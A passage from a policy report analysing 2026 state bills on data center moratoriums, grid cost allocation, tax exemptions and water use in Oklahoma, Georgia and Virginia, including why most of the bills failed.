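Like Vermont's bill, Senate Bill 1488 from Senator Kendal Sacchieri of Blanchard set a 100 MW threshold and paired a pause with a study. Unlike Vermont, Oklahoma already had large projects on the way. A developer had broken ground on a data center in Owasso in October 2025, and Google was planning others. Governor Kevin Stitt hoped to make the state the "high-tech data center capital of the world", according to KJRH's *Oklahoma lawmaker to host interim study on effects of data centers*. Stitt, Sacchieri and the majority in both chambers are Republicans.

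### What SB 1488 would have stopped

The bill would have prohibited building or establishing a data center in Oklahoma until November 1, 2029. According to BillTrack50's summary, it defined a data center as a facility designed for an electrical load of 100 MW or more whose main purpose was to store, manage and process digital data. The definition included backup power, cooling and other supporting equipment. Unlike Vermont's threshold, Oklahoma's was not limited to AI, so the ban would also have covered cloud storage sites of that size. The threshold applied to designed load, so developers presumably could not have avoided the ban by starting small and expanding later.

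During the pause, the Corporation Commission, the elected three-member body that regulates Oklahoma's large utilities, would have studied how data centers affect water supplies, wastewater plants, utility rates and property values. It would also have looked for the best locations for data centers, with security in mind, and recommended rules to protect the grid, the environment and residents' privacy. Cooper's *Senate Fiscal Summary*, an estimate for legislators, put the cost of hiring an outside consultant for this work at $300,000 to $400,000.

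The commission's findings were due before the pause ended, but they might have come too late for legislators to act before construction resumed. Oklahoma's regular session starts in February, so if the commission had reported in October 2029, construction could have resumed before legislators next met. Vermont's bill left ample time between the findings and the end of the pause.

Sacchieri argued mainly that the state knew too little about the long-term effects of data centers. In the Oklahoma Senate press release *Senator Sacchieri Files Legislation to Address Unknown Impacts of Data Centers*, she objected to letting companies put them "anywhere and everywhere" before anyone had thought those effects through. "The goal is not to halt progress," she added. She told The Frontier, a nonprofit newsroom, that legislators could not tell what rules to write without knowing the effects. She expected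 wide support from residents.

She also presented the pause as modest. She told the Tulsa Flyer that developers could still have bought land while it lasted and might have returned with "an even better product". She disliked the tax breaks that developers seek and wanted to know more about where their water would come from. Another of her bills, SB 1215, would have limited state and local governments' use of nondisclosure agreements.

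Letting developers buy land could have undermined the study of ideal locations. Companies could have spent three years lining up sites for 2029, and the state might have found it hard to refuse them once it decided where data centers should go.

### Two committees and no hearing

On February 3, 2026, the Senate referred SB 1488 to the Rules Committee and then to Appropriations. Both committees had to approve it before the full Senate could vote, and FastDemocracy's *SB 1488* lists no vote in either. Also on February 3, the Sand Springs city council voted 6–1 to approve a zoning change for a data center project while residents held up signs against it.

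By late March, SB 1488 had not received a committee hearing and had effectively missed the crossover deadline. Southwest Ledger's *House gives big support to data center bill* quoted Sacchieri calling it "dead for the year most likely". Representative Gann signed on as its House author on April 14, too late to make much difference. The bill died when the legislature ended its session on May 14.

Senate leaders do not seem to have explained publicly why the bill got no hearing. The study's $400,000 cost was probably not the reason, since it is about 0.003 percent of the $12.59 billion state budget for 2026 (Oklahoma Senate, 2026).

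In February, the House Utilities Committee rejected a bill by Representative Jim Shaw to ban taxpayer subsidies for very large electricity users and stop utilities from passing those users' costs on to other ratepayers. It failed 2–6 because most members thought it infringed on property rights, according to OK Energy Today's *One data center bill fails in committee* (2026). The vote suggests that a ban on construction, a stricter measure, would have had little chance in the House even if the Senate had passed it.

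Republican leaders had also spent the previous year trying to attract the industry. SB 480, a 2025 law that made it easier for businesses to develop their own power supply, passed 46–0 in the Senate and 90–0 in the House. Representative Brad Boles, one of its two main authors, said it positioned Oklahoma "as a hub for future industries" (Southwest Ledger, *New state law clears path for power plant and data center*). Stitt would probably have vetoed a three-year ban, given his own ambitions for the state.

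The bill did not get a hearing, so data center companies had no occasion to testify against the pause, as opponents of Maryland's bill had done. Beale Infrastructure, a developer with projects near Tulsa, told The Frontier that it welcomed "constructive conversations" with lawmakers about policies affecting the industry.

### House Bill 2992: who pays for the grid

The legislature did pass a bill on the cost of connecting data centers to the grid. Boles, a Republican from Marlow, had filed House Bill 2992 as a shell bill, which stated a purpose but left the details for later. AARP's Oklahoma chapter supported it even in that form. Boles's position as chair of the House committee that oversees energy probably helped the bill, and he promised to protect household utility bills without stopping any projects. He was also running for a seat on the Corporation Commission, which would enforce much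 of the law.

Electricity bills were already an issue. In September 2025 the Public Service Company of Oklahoma (PSO), one of the state's two largest utilities, had asked for an increase of more than $10 a month for residential customers. Commission staff had said that demand from data centers and AI was a major factor in rising rates, according to Public Radio Tulsa (2025).

The House passed HB 2992 by 92–2 on March 23, weeks after the committee had rejected Shaw's bill, which included a similar protection for ratepayers. By then HB 2992 was the only bill aimed at data centers still pending. Representative Clay Staires, a co-author, counted nine such bills in the two chambers and said the other eight had failed to get out of committee. He had withdrawn one of them, HB 4219, when HB 2992 cleared its committee.

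The law covers new data centers, cryptocurrency mines and AI facilities that add at least 75 MW of demand, roughly that of 60,000 households. This threshold is lower than the moratorium's but three times that of Maryland's special rate. HB 2992 requires regulators to divide costs by "cost causation", meaning that whoever makes an expense necessary should pay for it. Boles gave the example of a new power plant that sends 80 percent of its output to a data center, which would then pay for 80 percent of the plant. Lee (2026) reports in *Oklahoma bill pushes grid costs to data center companies* that the same principle applies to wires, poles and substations.

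Like Vermont's vetoed bill, the law guards against a data center that closes early. Every electric supplier must write separate terms for these customers, usually with a contract of at least ten years. According to BillTrack50's *OK HB2992*, the terms must ensure that a customer that leaves or cuts its demand still covers any costs the utility has not recovered. The law applies to city utilities and rural cooperatives as well as the large private companies.

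How well this protection works will depend on the regulators, who must decide which costs a data center caused. That is easy for a substation that serves one data center, but harder for a transmission line that the utility would have needed eventually anyway. Foley & Lardner's *Proposed Legislation Pending in Oklahoma State Legislature*, a law firm's analysis written while the Senate was considering the bill, describes the protection as one against "unjust" rates "resulting directly from" service to large customers. A utility could argue that some increases result only indirectly, for example if new demand raises the price of fuel for every power plant.

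That version also excluded ordinary industrial customers and companies that build generation for "behind-the-meter" projects, which supply a site without going through the utility's meter. So a data center that used SB 480 to power itself might avoid the special terms, though it would put less demand on the grid.

The two largest utilities welcomed HB 2992, perhaps because it required little that they were not already doing. According to KGOU's *Stitt signs bill to prevent higher utility costs from data centers* (2026), PSO had already filed with the commission a separate rate for large customers, and Oklahoma Gas & Electric (OG&E) planned to do the same within weeks. Earlier in May, OG&E had agreed to power three Google data centers in Muskogee and Stillwater. The utility said Google would pay to connect them to the grid.

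### A weaker rule on notice

The main dispute was over what neighbors should be told. Senator Grant Green, a Republican farmer and rancher who carried HB 2992 in the Senate, worried about losing thousands of acres of prime farmland. In late April the Senate unanimously passed his amended version, which would have required a developer to give 60 days' notice before buying land and to hold a public meeting. The notice would have gone to the commission, county commissioners and every property owner within five miles, according to the Oklahoma Senate's *Senate Passes Data Center Ratepayer Protection Act with Added Transparency Requirements*.

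The House rejected these changes, and negotiators from both chambers wrote a compromise:

| | Senate version, April | Final law, May |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer must give notice | 60 days before buying land | Within 60 days after buying it |
| Which neighbors receive it | Owners within five miles | Owners of adjoining land |
| Public meeting | Required | Not required |

The final rule also excludes land inside cities and designated industrial areas. A developer who fails to give notice faces a penalty of $1,500 a day, which is small compared with the cost of a hyperscale data center.

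Green had said in April that landowners deserved a say before a sale was final. After the signing, he still praised the law for preventing deals "behind closed doors" (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Boles, Green Applaud Governor for Signing Bill Protecting Consumers*, 2026). That overstates the compromise's effect, because a developer can own the land for almost two months before telling neighbors, although they may still learn of a project earlier than they otherwise would.

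Both chambers passed the compromise unanimously on May 5. Stitt signed it on May 11, and it took effect on July 1. "Oklahoma is open for business," he said in the same press release, adding that the state welcomed data centers that would grow "the right way".

### Tax breaks and groundwater

Legislators did much less about incentives. Oklahoma exempts manufacturing facilities from property tax for five years, and data centers can qualify. The state covers the tax, so taxpayers across Oklahoma presumably bear the cost while the local area gets the investment and construction jobs.

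House Speaker Kyle Hilbert, a Republican, filed HB 4424 to remove data centers from the exemption. He told Oklahoma Voice that he expected data center regulation to be a main theme of the session, but HB 4424 seems to have died in committee with most of the other data center bills. Another bill on the same exemption, SB 237, reached the governor on May 14, but its title mentions battery storage and not data centers.

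Representative Amanda Clinton, a Tulsa Democrat, proposed keeping the incentives but requiring officials to publish details of large projects before approving them. Her proposal did not become law either, nor did HB 4194, by Republican Mark Chapman, which would have required companies to dismantle disused data centers within a year and restore the land.

The legislature did restrict data centers' water use. SB 259, a broader groundwater law, prohibits data centers from using groundwater in open-air evaporative cooling, which loses water to the atmosphere. To get a groundwater permit, a data center must now use a closed-loop or similar system. The rule does not cover water from rivers or lakes. Stitt held a joint ceremonial signing for SB 259 and HB 2992 on August 6, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Lawmakers Mark Signing of Landmark Data Center Protections* (2026).

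### Prospects for 2027

The two laws addressed parts of Sacchieri's complaint about rates and water, but the legislature did not order the study she wanted. Clinton's HB 3392, which proposed a study without a pause, also failed. Another Clinton bill would have created a public list of large data centers and their electricity and water use, which no state agency was tracking.

After the session, Sacchieri requested an interim study (an inquiry legislators hold between sessions) titled "Data Centers and what all they mean for our state". Senate leaders assigned it to the Agriculture and Wildlife Committee, whose chair could decide whether to hold it. The Oklahoma Senate's *Interim Studies* page has presentations from many other studies but none from this one, so the study may not have taken place.

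House members held their own hearing on September 29, where nearly a dozen of them heard from developers, data center operators, environmental agencies, local officials and worried residents about how to regulate the industry (Murphy, 2026, *'Not enough data or expertise'*). Sacchieri does not appear to have announced a plan to refile the moratorium. Foley & Lardner expected the industry to watch the 2027 session closely for a similar bill because of such a bill's "potentially drastic effect".

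Meanwhile, the state's two largest cities had adopted their own pauses. Bennett-Steele (2026) reports in *Central Oklahoma cities extend pause on data center development* that Oklahoma City and nearby Edmond extended theirs into 2027. Tomlinson (2026) reports in *Tulsa data center moratorium likely to be extended through 2027* that Tulsa's council was likely to extend its moratorium too, and that councilors expected to finish new zoning rules by March 31, 2027. These pauses do not cover the rural land that Green was worried about.

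## Georgia: two pause bills in a leading data center market

Republicans hold the governor's office and both legislative chambers in Georgia, but the state's moratorium bills came mainly from Democrats. Ruwa Romman of Duluth and Derrick Jackson, House members who were both running for governor, each sponsored one. Jordan Ridley, a Republican from Woodstock, was among the co-sponsors of Romman's House Bill 1012. Jackson sponsored House Bill 1059 with four colleagues. Both bills would have barred counties, cities and other local bodies from issuing permits for new data centers of any size.

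### Eight months or thirty

HB 1012's ban was to run from the governor's signature until March 1, 2027, but the text from the Georgia General Assembly exempts permits issued before July 1, 2026. Counties could have kept approving data centers through June, so the pause would in effect have lasted eight months. Because the exemption covered individual permits rather than whole projects, a developer who had permission to clear a site by the end of June but no building permit would presumably have had to wait.

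The end date would have left the state little time to write its own rules. Georgia's 2026 session ran from mid-January to early April, so on a similar calendar in 2027, legislators would have had about seven weeks before permits resumed. Local governments could have used the full eight months to revise their zoning.

The ban in the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1059* (2026) would have lasted two and a half years, from July 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028. The bill would also have created a 14-member commission to study how data centers affect the grid, water, health and housing, and to recommend either a statewide zoning ordinance or a model for local governments to copy.

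The commission's report under HB 1059 was due on October 1, 2029, nine months after the pause ended, probably because the bill called for a three-year study but only a thirty-month ban. The legislature would not ordinarily have met again until January 2030, so developers could have spent a full year getting permits under the old rules. Oklahoma's bill also risked such a gap, but HB 1059 made one almost certain unless the commission finished early or legislators extended the ban.

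The bill's findings call for an "independent study", but several of the commission's seats would have gone to people with a stake in the result. The governor's three appointees had to come from a private utility, an electric cooperative and Georgia Transmission, which runs power lines. The head of the utility commission would have filled two seats. Three more were for state agencies, including the economic development department, which advertises Georgia's data center tax breaks. Legislative leaders of both parties would have filled the remaining six and could have chosen residents or local officials, but the bill did not require it.

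### What counted as a data center

Both bills define a data center as a facility, a campus or a group of connected facilities that "houses working servers" and was developed to "cool, secure, and connect data associated with applications and services". An ordinary office with a server room would probably not have counted, because it was developed for people. A separate server building for a hospital, university or bank would likely have counted, however little power it used, as would a new building on an existing data center campus.

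Other Georgia measures were narrower than the moratorium, which would have covered even a 5 MW data center. The state utility commission's rule on large customers applies above 100 MW, and House Bill 528, a proposal for public reporting of energy and water use, would have applied starting at 30 MW.

Neither moratorium bill restricted state agencies or utilities. Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility, could have kept building power plants for data centers while the data centers waited for permits. The Georgia Municipal Association, whose member cities would have temporarily lost the power to issue those permits, listed its position on both bills as "Evaluating".

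### Atlanta's growth and the utility commission

Georgia had far more at stake than Vermont. State auditors counted 63 active data centers, 35 under construction and 249 announced, most of them around Atlanta (Tagami, 2026, *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*). The findings in HB 1059 put the total at about 93, including planned sites, and one industry research firm counted more than 200. The counts probably differ in what they treat as a data center. By the auditors' count, there are four or five projects announced or under construction for every active data center, although developers often announce projects that they never build.

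Georgia Power plans to add about 13 GW of capacity, mostly for data centers, which would nearly double its current capacity, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). It expects to spend more than $52 billion on the expansion through 2030.

The company has frozen its base rates for three years, though it can still charge separately for fuel and storm repairs. It has also promised that revenue from data centers will put $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical household's bill from 2029. Bills could still rise, but by less than they would without that revenue.

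Georgia's elected utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, decides such matters. In November 2025, two Democrats unseated Republican incumbents on the commission, and rising energy costs and data centers became a major campaign issue for 2026, according to The Covington News' *Resistance to data centers fuels flood of Georgia bills targeting the industry*. More commission seats would be on the ballot in November 2026.

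The commission's 2025 rule already requires new customers above 100 MW to pay the costs of serving them, according to The Center Square's *Georgia lawmakers greenlight data center bill*. A commission spokesman told the Georgia Recorder (2026) that other states had since adopted versions of the rule and found it very effective. Senator Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican from Rome, said the rule had "enough loopholes in it to drive a truck through". The commission can also change the rule without the legislature, which it could not do with a law.

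### The arguments over a pause

Romman argued mainly that mistakes would be hard to undo. "You can't really restore the land to what it used to be," she told the Georgia Recorder, adding that many counties and cities felt overwhelmed and were still working out what policy they wanted. She told The Atlanta Voice that the pause would also let Georgians vote on the commission seats before more projects went ahead. "We're not saying we don't want data centers, we're saying we want more time," she said. Her bill describes data centers as a valuable economic resource.

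The argument for a pause is stronger for land than for electricity bills. A pause on local permits would have protected farmland near a proposed site for eight months, but it would not have stopped Georgia Power from committing to power plants that might last for decades. Many local governments could also pause data centers on their own, and at least eight did so in 2025. HB 1012 would have extended the pause to places that had not considered one and to places that wanted the projects.

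According to Romman, the Georgia Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill before meeting with her. Its president, Chris Clark, had made the case for the industry the previous summer in *Georgia's Future Will Be Built on Data, Not Oil* (Clark, 2025), which calls data centers "critical economic engines" that bring other growth, in rural areas as well as around Atlanta. Clark (2026) argues that future jobs will go where the infrastructure, research and energy capacity are now, and that without them Georgia could let foreign competitors define its future.

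The Data Center Coalition, which also opposed Maryland's bill, said its members already paid the full cost of their electricity and used water sustainably. Khara Boender, its director of state policy, said the commission's rule and the rate freeze protected households. Boender wanted policies that would let Georgia "compete for this investment".

An eight-month delay probably would not have driven the industry out of a market this attractive. Clark himself said in WSB Radio's *Georgia Chamber of Commerce CEO believes there is value in data center* that the state had much more to offer than tax breaks. But a company choosing between states for a single project might have gone elsewhere, and might also have doubted that the pause would end on time. Companies would have found HB 1059 much harder to wait out than the eight-month pause.

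Both bills died in committee when the session ended in the early hours of April 3. HB 1012 went to the House Governmental Affairs Committee, and FastDemocracy lists no action after its second reading. The last action recorded for HB 1059 in BillTrack50's *GA HB1059* (2026) is its second reading on February 2. According to Inside Climate News' *Bills to Protect Ratepayers From Data Centers Fail in Georgia Legislature*, HB 1012 had little chance from the start because of the size of the Republican majority.

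### The narrower bills

Legislators from both parties backed measures on tax breaks and electricity costs. Some passed one chamber easily, but none became law, and Republican opposition to a moratorium doesn't explain why.

| Bill | What it would have done | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| SB 408 | End the data center tax exemption in 2027, five years early | No Senate vote |
| SB 410 | End the exemption for new data centers | Passed the Senate 32–21, died in the House |
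| SB 476 | End the exemption to help pay for income tax cuts | Passed the Senate 32–18; the final tax law kept the exemption |
| SB 34 | Keep data center costs out of household rates | Senate adjourned before a vote |
| HB 1063 | Require protective contracts with large data centers | Passed the House 159–5, died in the Senate |

HB 528 failed as well, as did a proposal to stop local governments from signing nondisclosure agreements about energy and water use.

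### What the tax exemption costs

Since 2018, Georgia has waived state and local sales taxes on servers and some construction materials for large data centers. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), which summarizes a University of Georgia study, puts the state's lost revenue at $474.2 million in fiscal year 2025. It estimates that 70 percent of the data centers would have come without the exemption.

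The auditors at first credited the exemption with about 28,000 construction jobs and 5,500 permanent ones. In January they corrected the figures to less than a third of that, GPB (2026) reports. The first version had counted the jobs at every data center, but the study attributes only 30 percent of the activity to the exemption, which leaves 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 permanent ones.

Legislators worked with much larger estimates of the cost. In February, the Senate Finance Committee debated bills on the exemptions using a figure of roughly $1.5 billion a year, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation, a free-market think tank. The source of that figure is unclear. The Georgia Recorder reports $1.5 billion as the study's total for all the years since 2018, so someone may have mistaken a cumulative figure for an annual one.

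Another possible explanation is that the governor's budget office raised its estimate of data center sales tax breaks for fiscal year 2026 that month from $327 million to $2.5 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). The new estimate covers local as well as state taxes and includes a second exemption for bulk purchases of computer equipment. At current tax rates, the state's share would be about $1.3 billion.

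The second exemption also meant that ending the first would have raised little money right away. *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 410* (Griffin and Dunn, 2026) estimates that about 82 percent of the equipment purchases would qualify for the second exemption until it expires at the end of 2028. SB 410 would have raised $55 million to $78 million in its first year, rising to $389 million to $556 million by fiscal year 2030. The lower figures assume that 30 percent of the activity losing the exemption would not take place.

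### Why the exemption survived

Senator Matt Brass, a Republican from Newnan who chairs the Senate Rules Committee, had voted for the exemption in 2018. The site of Project Sail, a proposed $17 billion campus on more than 800 acres, is down the road from his home. Brass said the local opposition "probably flipped me 100% on the issue", according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026). His bill, SB 410, would have let existing data centers keep their exemptions.

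Kenny Mullins, who leads a council of construction unions in the Atlanta area, said that ending the exemption early would break a promise to companies and workers. House Speaker Jon Burns, a Republican, had noted in January that many people had made decisions based on the tax break. Governor Brian Kemp gave a similar reason for vetoing a pause on the exemption in 2024, writing that an "abrupt" change would undermine investments that companies had already planned. SB 410 largely addressed that objection by exempting existing data centers from the change, though developers still negotiating for sites might have lost out.

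The chambers also disagreed about how to spend the money. Senators wanted to cut income taxes, and House members wanted to limit property taxes. In the end, the House left the data center exemption off the list of tax breaks to repeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push* (2026). The final income tax bill ended 13 other tax breaks, worth about $10.4 million in the first year. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) calculated that legislators approved more than three dollars in new tax breaks for every dollar they eliminated.

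Boender thanked Kemp and the legislators after the session. The repeal, she said, would have signaled that Georgia was "closed for business".

### Who would pay if the data centers never came

Hufstetler's SB 34 would have forbidden Georgia Power to charge households for the fuel, power plants and transmission lines that serve data centers. HB 1063, by Republican Representative Brad Thomas, would instead have required longer contracts with data centers, upfront payments, and protection for other customers if a data center left early. Oklahoma passed a similar law that spring.

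The difference matters most if Georgia Power builds for customers who never arrive. A contract allows the utility to recover money from a data center that signs and then leaves, but not from one that never signs. SB 34 would have given households more protection, although regulators would still have had to decide which costs to assign to data centers, as in Oklahoma. Amy Sharma, who directs the nonprofit Science for Georgia, described a dispute in Fayetteville over whether new high-voltage lines were for data centers or residents. She said a utility could call such lines "grid strengthening".

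Georgia Power opposed SB 34 as Hufstetler wrote it and was neutral on the contract approach. Aaron Mitchell, a senior vice president, said the original bill would interfere with the commission's job of setting rates. Bob Sherrier, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, replied that the bill would remove only the flexibility to charge households and small businesses for data center costs.

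In late February a Senate committee replaced SB 34's text with language based on HB 1063. Hufstetler tried to restore the original text on the Senate floor on February 26, and about a dozen Republicans signed on to his amendment. The amendment appeared to have enough support to pass, but the Senate abruptly adjourned before any vote (The Current, 2026). Harold Jones, the Democratic leader, said he had never seen the chamber refuse to debate a bill in more than a decade as a legislator.

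A week later, senators attached similar contract language to SB 410, Brass's tax bill. According to Georgia Recorder's *Georgia lawmakers move to wind down perks for data centers* (2026), they used a procedural move to block amendments that would have added Hufstetler's stronger version. Hufstetler voted for the bill anyway, calling it a start but saying "the protection is not there".

Each chamber had passed a bill with contract rules close to those the commission already used, but neither passed the other's bill. Thomas had argued that putting the rules into law would stop a future commission from quickly weakening them. Burns said the House would keep working on the issue after the session.

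### The calls for a pause return

A statewide moratorium remained under discussion after both bills failed. Keisha Lance Bottoms, who won the Democratic nomination for governor, proposed imposing one if elected. Kemp, who could not run again, warned in June that her proposal would threaten the state's economy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kemp warns Lance Bottoms’s anti-data center approach dangerous for Georgia* (2026).

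The debate then moved to the coast, where OpenAI had unveiled plans for a $20 billion data center in Effingham County, near Savannah. On August 28, US Senator Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, called for a moratorium in Georgia, citing a lack of transparency about the project (Nelson, 2026, *Warnock calls for data center moratorium in Georgia*). Several coastal governments had already adopted pauses, and Savannah's council was preparing to vote on one (Van Brimmer, 2026, *Coastal Georgia data center lockdown?*).

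The Georgia Chamber responded with a publicity campaign. Its new Georgia Digital Infrastructure Alliance, which includes industry leaders and utility representatives, planned to start briefing policymakers around the state in September, according to Capitol Beat. In October the state chapter of the environmental group Sierra Club (2026) called for a halt to new data center construction until Georgia has safeguards in place. Unlike the two bills that died in April, that pause would have no fixed end date.

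## Virginia: no new approvals until the waiting projects have power

Virginia's House Bill 1515 stalled even though its sponsor, Fairfax County Democrat Delegate Irene Shin, belonged to a House majority that had just grown, and a Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, had taken office that month. In Georgia, most of the sponsors belonged to the minority party.

Virginia also had more data centers than any other state. Northern Virginia alone has 35 percent of the world's hyperscale data centers, according to Cardinal News (2026). The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group, found that Virginia is the only state where data centers use more than a fifth of the electricity, Seltzer reports in *Data center regulation was a hot topic in General Assembly*.

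### Two ways for the pause to end

The main provision of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1515* (2026) would bar localities from giving final approval to a rezoning, special exception, special use permit, site plan or plan of development for a new data center. The ban would end on July 1, 2028, or upon "the fulfillment of all pending requests for interconnection to distribution service" from data centers, whichever came first.

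The bill had no emergency clause, so it would have taken effect on July 1, 2026, and the pause could have lasted at most two years. It set no size threshold of its own. Unlike the bills in Vermont and Oklahoma, it ordered no study. It bound only local governments, so state agencies could have kept issuing permits, and utilities could have kept building lines and accepting new requests for power.

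### The argument about the queue

Supporters first pointed to the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for a grid connection. Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, had contracts with data center customers for 47 GW, of which about 10 GW had reached the final stage, according to Virginia Conservation Network's *Support HB1515*, a briefing from a coalition of environmental groups. At full power, 47 GW would match the electricity use of about 38 million average US households, while Virginia has fewer than 4 million households.

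Dominion signs up data centers in three stages. A first letter authorizes the utility to design the substation and other equipment the site will need, and a second authorizes it to start building them. The last stage is the Electric Service Agreement, the contract for the power itself, in which the customer commits to a level of use that often rises over several years. A developer who withdraws before signing that agreement owes Dominion what the utility has spent so far, which is little compared with the cost of a data center. Roughly 37 GW of the 47 GW was still at the earlier stages, so the total is better read as what these customers might eventually use than as a forecast.

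Even so, approved projects were already waiting for power. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a land conservation group, wrote in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for HB 1515* that some customers in Northern Virginia faced a seven-year wait and that numerous finished data centers had no power. Each new approval adds a project that needs the same lines and power plants. Supporters wanted local governments to stop approving projects until the utilities had caught up, and Bolthouse called the bill "a pro-orderly development bill".

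They also hoped to discourage land speculation. A residents' group in Orange County explained that Dominion connects projects according to engineering constraints rather than in the order they applied. A new project beside a transmission line might therefore get power within months while an older one elsewhere waits for years. This gave developers an incentive to propose projects near the lines in the hope of being connected before older ones. The Virginia Conservation Network expected a pause to show the industry that Virginia was short of power and that buying land in the right place would not help.

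The point about speculation is more convincing, because farmland often becomes valuable as a data center site through rezoning, which local governments control. But HB 1515 would not have changed how Dominion decides whom to connect first. An investor could also have bought land during the pause and waited until July 2028.

Many of the residents who wrote to legislators were more concerned about data centers being built near their homes than about the queue for power. About 20 of the comments came from Goochland County, near Richmond, where supervisors had created a special district in November 2025 to attract data centers. One resident described a plan for an eight-building campus on 900 acres beside a new housing development. HB 1515 would have delayed that project if it still lacked final approval in July 2026, whether or not there was power for it.

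### Could the queue have emptied?

The queue almost certainly would not have emptied before the end date, because some customers faced waits of seven years and the pause could last only two. A supporter from Wythe County conceded that two years would not clear the backlog but called it a start.

The bill's wording made an early end to the pause even less likely. It required utilities to fulfill "all pending requests", apparently including any that arrived during the pause, so a single stalled project could have kept the ban in force across the state. More requests were likely. A forecast commissioned by JLARC, the legislature's audit and review commission, found that unconstrained demand for power in Virginia would double within ten years, mainly because of data centers. The bill also didn't assign any official to determine when all the requests had been fulfilled.

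HB 1515's ban could also have prolonged itself. A developer often needs a rezoning first and a site plan later. Under the bill, a project that had its rezoning but not its site plan on July 1, 2026 would have had to stop, even if it had been waiting years for power. Dominion could hardly have connected a data center that the developer wasn't allowed to build, and the unfulfilled request would have helped keep the ban in place. The queue could have emptied only if every such developer had withdrawn.

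Projects with approved site plans could have gone ahead, since the bill did not mention building permits. The pause might have helped them a little by holding back competitors for the same grid equipment. The Virginia Conservation Network thought most projects, apparently meaning those at the final contract stage, already had their local approvals. That is plausible for the 10 GW but less plausible for the other 37 GW.

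The phrase "distribution service" could have caused another dispute. Distribution lines are the lower-voltage part of the grid, and some very large customers connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines instead. Their requests might not have counted, which would have made the queue look shorter than it was.

In practice, HB 1515 was a two-year pause. Two years is a reasonable time to rewrite zoning rules, but the condition that set the bill apart from the other five proposals would probably have had no effect.

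### Carried over to 2027

On February 2, 2026, a subcommittee recommended postponing the bill. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 1515* (2026), the House Rules Committee continued it to 2027 on February 6 by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. The sponsors of New York's bill announced it the same day.

Because the bill was carried over, legislators can amend it and vote on it in the 2027 session without refiling it. But if it passed in 2027 with its wording unchanged and took effect that July, the pause would last no more than a year. The Virginia Conservation Network's *Bill of the Day* (2026) lists HB 1515 as defeated rather than carried over.

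Governor Spanberger's support was doubtful in any case. In late January, her office told Cardinal News that "local leaders know their communities best" and that the state could help them decide whether to accept data centers. HB 1515 would have taken that decision away from them for up to two years.

### The reform group and the site assessment bill

Virginia legislators considered 61 data center bills in 2026 and sent 15 to the governor (MultiState, 2026). Many came from an earlier effort to regulate the industry without stopping it. A reform group's platform, *Four Pillars* (2025), begins with protecting households and businesses from the cost of the industry's energy infrastructure. Two Democrats (Senator Russet Perry and Delegate Michelle Maldonado) and two Republicans (Senator Richard Stuart and Delegate Michael Webert) sponsored bills for that purpose. Perry, whose Loudoun County district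 has the world's largest concentration of data centers, said the period of unregulated growth had to end, according to *Bipartisan legislators look to wrangle Virginia’s data center growth*.

Only seven of about two dozen data center bills survived the 2025 session. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican who thought data centers were a local matter, then vetoed one that would have made developers study how a project would affect its surroundings.

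Delegate Josh Thomas, a Democrat from Prince William County, brought the idea back in 2026 as HB 153, and the House passed it 90–7 in January. The Senate approved the final version 29–10 on March 14 (VPAP, *HB153*, 2026). Spanberger signed HB 153 and Senator Danica Roem's matching SB 94, and the law took effect on July 1 (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor Spanberger Highlights New Laws in Effect*, 2026).

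Before a locality approves a rezoning or special permit for a large new data center, the developer must now assess how the center's noise would affect homes and schools within 500 feet. Localities may also ask for a study of water, farmland, parks, historic sites and forests. According to PolicyRisk, the law exempts expansions of less than 100 MW at sites that already have approval. An expansion just under that limit could be almost as big as a hyperscale data center.

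The law also leaves local zoning authority intact, so supervisors can approve a project even if its study shows a noise problem. It gives residents better information, but it will not slow down a county that wants data centers.

Another Thomas bill, HB 155, would have done more by requiring a certificate from the State Corporation Commission, Virginia's utility regulator, for any new facility that needs more than 25 MW. The commission would have considered whether the grid had enough capacity and whether other customers' bills would rise. Thomas told Cardinal News that the state needed "an adult in the room". Piedmont Environmental Council's *Two Bills with potential to pause data center approvals* recommends passing it together with HB 1515, which makes sense because the certificate would have dealt with the shortage of power after the pause ended. The Senate passed its own version, SB 619,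 23–16, but a House subcommittee tabled it, and HB 155 never left committee.

The House also postponed a bill by Delegate John McAuliff, a Democrat, to make data centers pay for the infrastructure built for them. Dominion and Appalachian Power objected that the bill would limit the commission's discretion over rates. The Data Center Coalition called it unnecessary because regulators had already approved a new rate class for Dominion's largest customers. That rate class starts in January 2027 and includes 14-year contracts, minimum charges and exit fees (Virginia Business' *House subcommittee punts on data center bill* (2026)).

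Shin got four other energy bills signed. One, HB 892, orders an investigation of whether utilities overestimate future demand. That question matters for the 47 GW because households could pay for power plants and lines that speculative projects never use.

### The fight over the tax exemption

The session's biggest dispute was over the sales tax exemption for data centers. Virginia waives the tax on computers and other equipment for data centers that invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 jobs, with lower requirements in poorer areas. MultiState values the exemption at $1.6 billion a year.

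The Senate's budget would have ended the exemption on January 1, 2027, eight years early. According to Fortune (2026), 21 Democrats and seven Republicans voted for that plan. The House wanted to keep the exemption but attach conditions. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), data centers would have had to remove on-site power plants that emit carbon dioxide by July 2027, meet clean energy targets ten years ahead of Dominion, and install cleaner backup generators by July 2031. In Maryland, by contrast, HB 120's sponsors wanted gas or nuclear plants built beside every new data center.

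Both sides were guessing how companies would respond. Stuart, the Republican senator from the reform group, said that ending the exemption "ain't going to slow this train down one iota". Virginia's Department of Taxation reported that 90 percent of data center investment would not have happened without the exemption. Georgia's auditors had estimated only 30 percent for their state's exemption, so Stuart had some reason to be skeptical.

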